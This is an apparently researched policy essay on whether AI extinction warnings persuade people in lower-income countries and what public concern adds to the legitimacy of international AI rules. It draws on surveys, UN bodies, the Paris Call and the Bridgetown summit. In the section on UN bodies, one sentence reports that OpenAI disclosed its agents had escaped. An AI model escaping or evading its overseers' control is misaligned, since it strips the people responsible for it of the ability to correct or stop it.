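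Trust was also slightly higher in countries with more income inequality. Cologna and colleagues suggest that people who see their governments as corrupt may regard scientists as a more trustworthy alternative, but they call the evidence tentative because they had too little data to test the idea well. If they are right, a scientist's warning might carry particular weight in countries where people see the government as corrupt.

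This survey has several limits as evidence about AI warnings:

- **The speakers.** It asked about scientists in general. Americans trust AI scientists less than other scientists, and the survey did not cover executives at all.
- **The samples.** The survey was online, and in India, Kenya and Nigeria, among other countries, people could answer only in English or French. It probably reached too many educated people.
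- **The scale.** The researchers' statistical checks did not support the assumption that people in different countries use the trust scale in the same way. A score of 3.8 in one country and 3.6 in another may not reflect a real difference in trust.

High trust doesn't guarantee a large effect. In the climate experiment, people who trusted climate scientists less raised their estimates of scientific agreement more, because their initial estimates were lower. So if trust is similar in richer and poorer countries, there is one less reason to expect smaller effects in poorer ones, but the effects may still differ.

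Local support for a warning may matter more than trust in scientists as a group. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026) describes four studies of about 55,000 Americans on environmental, health and technology crises. Scientists and public consensus were more effective than government and industry leaders at persuading people to act, especially when scientists and ordinary citizens supported the same solution. If this holds elsewhere, a letter from foreign executives would do little to persuade people in a country where few local scientists or citizens have taken up the issue. But all the participants were American, so none had to judge a speaker from a much richer country.

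A warning could also have less effect on people who have other priorities. Cologna and colleagues asked people how much priority scientists should give to each of four goals, and how much they thought scientists actually gave. The gap was widest for reducing poverty. Someone who thinks scientists neglect poverty may take a warning about extinction as further evidence that scientists care about the wrong things. But the published gap is an average across all 68 countries, so it doesn't show whether the gap is wider in poorer ones.

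Pressing problems probably affect what people do about a warning more than whether they believe it. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public ranks low. In a country where food prices or jobs come first, a warning could raise estimates of the danger as much as it does elsewhere without putting new pressure on politicians.

Among people who read a warning, the effect on beliefs seems somewhat more likely to be larger in lower-income countries than smaller. Several studies suggest that unfamiliar arguments have more effect, and there is little evidence of the distrust that might cancel this out. But the prediction is weak because it applies a difference between individuals to whole countries. There is even less basis for predicting a difference in support for policy, because the climate message barely changed such support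 anywhere.

### Adding an experiment to an existing survey

Gallup's planned 140-country survey could be used to test this question directly. In each country, Gallup could randomly assign a third of respondents to a warning from a local scientist, a third to the same warning from an American executive, and the rest to a passage of equal length on another subject. Interviewers would have to read the texts aloud where many people cannot read. With 1,000 people in each of 20 lower-income and 20 richer countries, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations between the two groups of countries in the effect of either warning. This assumes that effects vary within each group as much as in the earlier calculation.

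Comparing the two warnings would show whether distant speakers are less persuasive. To test the role of exposure, interviewers could ask people before the warning whether they had heard that AI might cause human extinction. If warnings are more effective in lower-income countries because people there have heard less about this risk, *d* should shrink towards zero when researchers compare people who had heard equally little.

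## What public concern contributes to the legitimacy of international AI rules

If warnings made people in most countries more worried about AI, governments could use that worry to justify international limits on the technology. But people who want limits may still reject the international body that sets them. Even if they accept it, the body may not deserve their acceptance.

Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that an institution has the right to make rules, which is separate from whether it actually has that right. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2020) bases the actual right on whether the institution lives up to values such as justice and democracy. A government that controls the news might convince its citizens that a treaty body is legitimate even though nobody outside the government had any influence on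 it. A fair and competent body might also be unpopular because few people have heard of it.

Agreeing with a policy is different from accepting the authority of the body that makes it. Someone may want a worldwide ban on superintelligence but object to the United Nations imposing one. Someone else may think a 90-day waiting period between AI models is foolish but accept it because a body they respect adopted it. The best evidence of perceived legitimacy is that people accept decisions they dislike, which surveys about AI seldom measure. Lundgren and Tallberg, for example, plausibly argue that rules in line with citizens' preferences are more likely to win trust and compliance, but their experiment measured which rules people preferred, not whether they would obey a body that decided against them.

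Dellmuth and Tallberg point out that an international organisation seen as lacking legitimacy may lose members, as the European Union lost Britain. It may also struggle to win governments' support for ambitious policies, and governments may not carry out its rules, as has often happened with the International Monetary Fund. Non-compliance would be especially serious for limits on AI training, because one country with enough computing power could defeat their purpose by ignoring them.

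Public concern does less to establish a right to rule. Widespread fear is a good reason for a government to address a danger, but fear of AI in Canada cannot give an international body authority over people in Kenya whom nobody consulted. Public fear also can't show that the danger is real or that the body is competent to deal with it. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 called for "strong public buy-in" without specifying which countries' publics had to agree.

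### From worry to acceptance

Worry about AI can raise a body's perceived legitimacy only if several other things follow. A worried person has to want someone to act, prefer that countries act together, and accept the particular body that makes the rules. People can stop at any point along the way:

| From | To | Someone who stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI | Demand for action | Fears AI but thinks that no rule would help |
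| Demand for action | Preference for international action | Wants strict national rules and distrusts other governments |
| Preference for international action | Acceptance of a particular body | Wants a treaty, but not one run by the United States and China |

The effect of a warning may therefore shrink along the way. Suppose it makes 10 more people in every 100 worried, and half of them continue at each of the three steps:

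10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

Only about one more person in 100 would accept the body. These figures are invented, but the effect shrank similarly in the climate experiments, where messages greatly changed what people thought scientists believed and barely changed their support for policy.

There is reasonable evidence that people who worry about AI are more likely to want action on it. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulating it more strongly, while political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. But people also want rules for other reasons. Support for regulation was among the highest in China, where the preference for safety over innovation was too weak to be statistically significant. In a 2024 poll by The Elders, 65% supported more international governance of AI and 60% saw AI as a significant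 threat, so at least 5% wanted more governance but did not see AI as a significant threat.

The preference for international action is much weaker. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people chose proposals for international regulation only about 3 percentage points more often than proposals for national regulation. The true preference is slightly larger, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals were international or both were national, so this feature could not affect the choice. If *p* is the share who chose the international proposal when the other was national, then:

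0.57 × (2*p* − 1) = 0.03

*p* ≈ 0.53

People therefore preferred international regulation by about 53% to 47%. The same calculation gives about 61% to 39% for safety over innovation.

Support for international regulation was weakest in the two countries that a treaty most needs. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. People who generally favoured cooperation between countries, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, were also more supportive of international rules for AI. Someone without that attitude could become much more afraid of AI and only want stricter regulation from their own government.

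Warnings of catastrophe might still help at this step. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than in workplaces or policing, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because harm from military AI so obviously crosses borders. Human extinction would affect every country, so warnings about it might increase support for international rules more than warnings about job losses would, though nobody appears to have tested this.

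Even people who want international rules may not accept the body that makes them. The Elders' question about international governance did not name such a body. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* separates the need for oversight from trust in the overseer. In its survey of 2,000 American adults, respondents very strongly favoured monitoring the most powerful AI systems, then chose which of six types of organisation they would trust most to manage them. Without the second question, support for oversight could easily be mistaken for trust in whoever offers to provide it.

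### What kind of agreement people prefer

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* reports the largest experiment on the design of an international AI agreement. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024, using a conjoint experiment that varied four features of the proposed agreements.

| Feature | Versions | Main result |
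|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 out of 195 | People strongly preferred broad participation |
| Who leads the drafting | The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together | People preferred the UN across the six countries |
| Enforcement | Global, multilateral, domestic or none | Some kinds of enforcement were strongly supported |
| Subject | User data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general | User data attracted the most support |

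Gallego and colleagues presented these results in conference slides and do not appear to have published a paper yet. The slides plot the effects without giving exact sizes. Each country's chart has a scale from roughly 40 or 45% to 55%, so changing one feature probably changed a proposal's chance of being chosen by at most about 15 percentage points.

The preference for rules on user data is surprising because respondents who ranked seven AI risks most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their top concerns. Existential risk apparently ranked in the middle. Gallego and colleagues are unsure why proposals about data did better, but suggest that people may expect international rules to be more effective in that area. If so, people judge a proposal partly by whether they think it would work, and greater fear of extinction might do little to build support for a treaty that they expect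 to fail.

India and China are the only lower-income countries in this experiment, and they represent the others poorly. Both have large technology industries, and China is one of the two leading AI powers. Indian respondents were also judging an option in which India would help lead the drafting. People in Malawi or Bolivia, whose governments would have far less influence over a treaty, might care more about broad participation or doubt that a seat would give them any real power.

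The experiment measured which agreements people prefer, but they may also accept an agreement that is not their favourite. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, even the less popular versions of AI regulation scored above the midpoint of the support scale. A treaty led by the United States would probably be less popular in a survey than one led by the UN, but the survey could not show whether people would refuse to comply with the US-led treaty.

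### Whose praise and criticism counts

Most people know little about international organisations, so they may rely on what prominent people and groups say about them. Dellmuth and Tallberg tested this in January 2015 on 9,673 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Most participants read one sentence praising or criticising an organisation such as the UN or the IMF, either for how democratic it was or for how well it solved problems. The sentence came from civil society organisations, the participant's own government or the organisation itself. The control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

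On average, praise raised confidence by 0.24 points and criticism lowered it by 0.28. Praise from civil society organisations raised it by 0.36, and governments were about as persuasive as civil society. Organisations' praise of themselves had no significant effect, but confidence fell when they admitted to failings. It made no difference whether the message was about democracy or results.

Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that criticism affects confidence in international organisations more than praise does, but their evidence for this is weak. The two effects differ in strength by only 0.04 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, calculated from their published test. That test shows only that praise and criticism have different effects, which is unsurprising because praise raises confidence and criticism lowers it. Praise had the larger effect when civil society organisations or governments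 were speaking. The slight overall advantage of criticism comes from the international organisations' own statements, in which self-criticism lowered confidence but self-praise did not raise it.

The results suggest that a new AI body could not win confidence by promoting itself and would need governments or independent groups to vouch for it. The study did not test messages from scientists or company executives. Dellmuth and Tallberg had expected the most impartial speakers to be the most persuasive, which would favour scientists over executives who may gain from their own warnings. But governments were as persuasive as civil society groups, even though they have a stake in the organisations they belong to, so impartiality cannot be the only thing that makes a speaker persuasive.

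Party loyalty also matters, since a government's criticism lowered confidence significantly only among people who supported a governing party. If President Trump attacked a UN agreement on AI, the effect might be largely confined to Republicans. *Legitimacy Politics* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) reports that messages from political parties about the UN and NATO had more effect in the United States than in Germany, where the main parties were less divided. Most of the significant effects were among Democrats.

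A later experiment included two lower-income countries, the Philippines and South Africa, alongside Germany and the United States. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, tested favourable statements about international organisations, such as that an organisation gives its members an equal say, on 5,721 people in autumn 2016. Across the four countries together, each of the six kinds of statement raised confidence by between 0.24 and 0.42 points on the same scale.

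The results for individual countries were weak and inconsistent. Confidence generally rose in the United States and South Africa, though none of the South African effects was statistically significant. It barely changed in Germany and tended to fall in the Philippines. Only about 200 people per country received each statement, so chance could explain much of the variation. But these are the only such experiments described here that include countries below the high-income threshold, and they give little reason to assume that praise that works in the United Kingdom or Germany would also work in the Philippines.

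### The dispute over who sets the agenda

Critics object that a few wealthy countries and companies have put catastrophe at the top of the international AI agenda. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A ministry in a poor country may have only one official who understands AI. If that official spends a year negotiating limits on training runs that no local company could afford, there may be nobody to deal with online fraud, biased lending software or the loss of call-centre jobs.

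Two Ethiopian-born researchers have made versions of this argument. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist based in Ireland, argued in 2020 that Western companies were exporting AI to Africa to serve their commercial interests, with little regard for local needs. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors objected that the letter calling for a six-month pause ignored harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

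Safety rules could also make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (advanced AI chips) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In November 2026, participants at a UN summit in Barbados asked for shared regional pools of chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Under the draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would have to monitor any pool large enough to be useful.

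Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, take the opposite view. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi, where Marie Victoire Iradukunda has also been a researcher. They argue that poorer countries have extra reasons to worry about AI that can match or surpass people at most valuable work:

- Many of these countries compete through cheap labour, so automation could lead foreign companies to bring offshored work home.
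- Armed conflict is more common there, and AI could make it more destructive.
- Weak state institutions offer less protection against manipulation and against rulers who use AI to stay in power.
- If developers fail to make AI act on good values, the result could be a great loss of life or even human extinction, including in countries that had no part in building it.

Abungu and colleagues use Myanmar to illustrate how quickly foreign technology can transform a country. Internet access there rose from less than 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. This brought information and new ways to earn a living, but people also used online platforms to spread hate speech, which worsened ethnic violence. Abungu and colleagues accept that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of the attention of governments in countries like Myanmar. They think these governments should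 still use whatever influence they have over the development of advanced AI, because general concern about AI won't be enough.

The two sides agree about more than they seem to. Abungu and colleagues list extinction alongside job losses and cultural domination, and both sides want poorer countries to have more influence. They disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether work on preventing it takes time away from other problems. Experiments found little support for this distraction hypothesis, but they tested newspaper readers, so they cannot show how a small ministry would divide its time.

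None of these writers can speak for the public in lower-income countries. Abungu was studying at Cambridge and Iradukunda at Harvard when their paper appeared, and Birhane and Gebru also work in rich countries. The polls are a better guide to public opinion, and they show some support for international action. In The Elders' poll, 65% of respondents overall supported more international governance of AI. Even if every American respondent did, support must have averaged about 56% in the four lower-income countries. Brazilians, Indians and South Africans also preferred international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, while Americans were undecided. But neither survey included a question about rules to prevent extinction.

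### The UN bodies and the Paris Call

Warnings can also influence diplomats directly, regardless of public opinion. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September 2026 that the world could not ignore concerns from people working closely on AI that its development "is racing ahead of our understanding of the risks". That month, 135 national leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Their concerns may have been about weapons or jobs, but AI had become a diplomatic priority while few voters, at least in the United States, considered it a main issue.

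The UN already had two bodies on AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future* describes a scientific panel of 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines. All 193 member states established it by resolution, and it has released its first assessment. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* describes what member states could do with these bodies, from starting work on an international legal instrument to shutting them down.

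On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year and back it with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to finish the work.

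Two weeks before the summit, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signers. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

| | Who takes part | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 researchers from different regions | Evidence that every country can use |
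| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | Discussion, with no binding outcome so far |
| Guterres's framework | All UN member states, if they agree to develop it | Common safety measures, testing and independent oversight |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

The framework Guterres wants clearly fits the public preferences that Gallego and colleagues found better than the Paris Call does, because it would have broad participation, UN leadership and some form of oversight. The Paris Call includes far fewer countries than the 40 in the study's least inclusive option, and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Its strength is that some companies that build advanced AI have signed it, since a UN vote alone cannot secure their cooperation.

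Company involvement may reduce public support for AI rules in some countries but not in others. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred rules developed by governments to those developed by technology firms. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms' rules, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

A small, self-appointed group of countries can also be criticized as illegitimate. Dellmuth and Tallberg quote Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, who in 2010 called the G20 "a grouping without international legitimacy" because major countries had chosen its members. Støre, now prime minister, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, have jointly called for control of the most advanced AI models. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, a Finnish minister said that the Bridgetown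 summit heeded their call. The idea came from two rich countries, but bringing it to a summit hosted by Barbados and the UN gave others a chance to discuss and change it.

### Scientists from more countries

Having scientists from more countries explain the risks could widen acceptance. People in most countries trust scientists fairly well, and a local scientist is harder to dismiss as representing another country's priorities. But experiments that varied the speaker give little reason to expect a large effect. Brodeur and colleagues found that changing the speaker mattered much less than changing the message, and nobody has compared local with foreign scientists on AI risk.

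The UN panel is well placed to supply such speakers, if they talk about the evidence rather than the UN. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). If the 2015 results still hold, such praise from the head of the UN would not raise confidence in the UN's work on AI. People might discount a panel member's praise of a UN agreement for the same reason. A national science academy that had no part in drafting the agreement would probably be more convincing.

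Involving more scientists might weaken the warning, because a panel that represents the whole field would probably sound less alarming than an open letter. This could lower public concern but still raise perceived legitimacy, if people trust a body more when it reports disagreement honestly.

### Joining catastrophe to immediate harms

Negotiators could also combine rules against catastrophe with action on problems people already face, which surveys suggest would appeal to more people. In The Elders' poll, many more people worried about job losses from automation than saw AI as a significant threat. In the Seismic Foundation's test, messages about jobs and children also did better than messages about existential risk. There is also a substantive reason for the combination, since Abungu and colleagues trace unemployment, conflict and loss of control to the same advanced systems.

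The Bridgetown summit took this approach. Its participants supported an initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control and asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to build and use AI. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. The World Bank classifies Barbados as a high-income country, but many poorer countries have the same problem.

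A broader purpose can also lose supporters. In another experiment in their book, Dellmuth and Tallberg told Americans and Germans about invented organisations with different missions. Americans had less confidence in an organisation working on climate change or free trade than in one working on peace and security. A mission to reduce poverty raised confidence among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans. An AI treaty that also promised computing power for poorer countries might therefore gain support in India but lose it among American conservatives, whose senators could block ratification.

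Governments could reduce this risk by negotiating two separate agreements at the same time, one to set safety limits and one to fund access to computing. Poorer countries would then need some assurance that rich ones would not sign the safety agreement and abandon the other.

### Seats in decision-making

Giving more countries a vote has the most support of any proposal in surveys. Gallego and colleagues found a strong preference for broad participation, and Dellmuth and Tallberg cite earlier research by Johnson in which people saw organisations as less legitimate if they gave major powers a special say. But telling people that an organisation gives its members an equal say had only a modest effect on confidence across the four countries in 2016, and no significant effect in South Africa. Voting rights may matter more to governments than to people who don't hear the results of votes.

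The stronger argument for giving countries seats in AI rule-making is about legitimacy, and it would hold even if seats didn't change public opinion. Guterres said in Bridgetown that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). A training run in California or Beijing that ended in catastrophe would kill people in Lagos who had no vote in the United States or China. People in Lagos would also lose out if a ban delayed useful medicines or cheap tutoring.

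A government's seat in international talks does not guarantee its people any influence. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes building public participation into the UN dialogue and warns that AI governance will otherwise lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. Participation would help most where a government does not answer to voters. It would also produce better evidence than a poll, because participants could hear the arguments for and against a rule before judging it. Random selection would be important, since volunteers might be unusually worried or enthusiastic.

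The main drawback of giving more countries a seat is slower decisions. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of only the United States and China, which could admit other powerful countries later. They argue that an agreement is easier to adjust if few parties have to approve a change, and that these two countries have to be satisfied in any case. Other countries could join the agreement, but those that refused might face sanctions. This might be the quickest way to stop a dangerous project, but it gives great powers a special say and leaves control with a few countries, and the public seems to dislike both.

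The International Atomic Energy Agency has a 35-member board that combines countries with the most advanced nuclear technology and others that the full membership elects from each region. An AI agency with a similar board could act faster than an assembly of 193 states and still give poorer countries some votes on when to inspect a company or tighten a limit.

In the 2015 experiment, claims about solving problems raised confidence as much as claims about democracy. But a council of two could not rely on good results to win people over, because preventing a catastrophe produces no visible result. If AI never escapes human control, people will not know whether the rules prevented it or the danger was exaggerated, and those who made sacrifices for the rules may suspect exaggeration. People could at least check who had a vote, what evidence the council published and whether it applied the rules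 to its own members.
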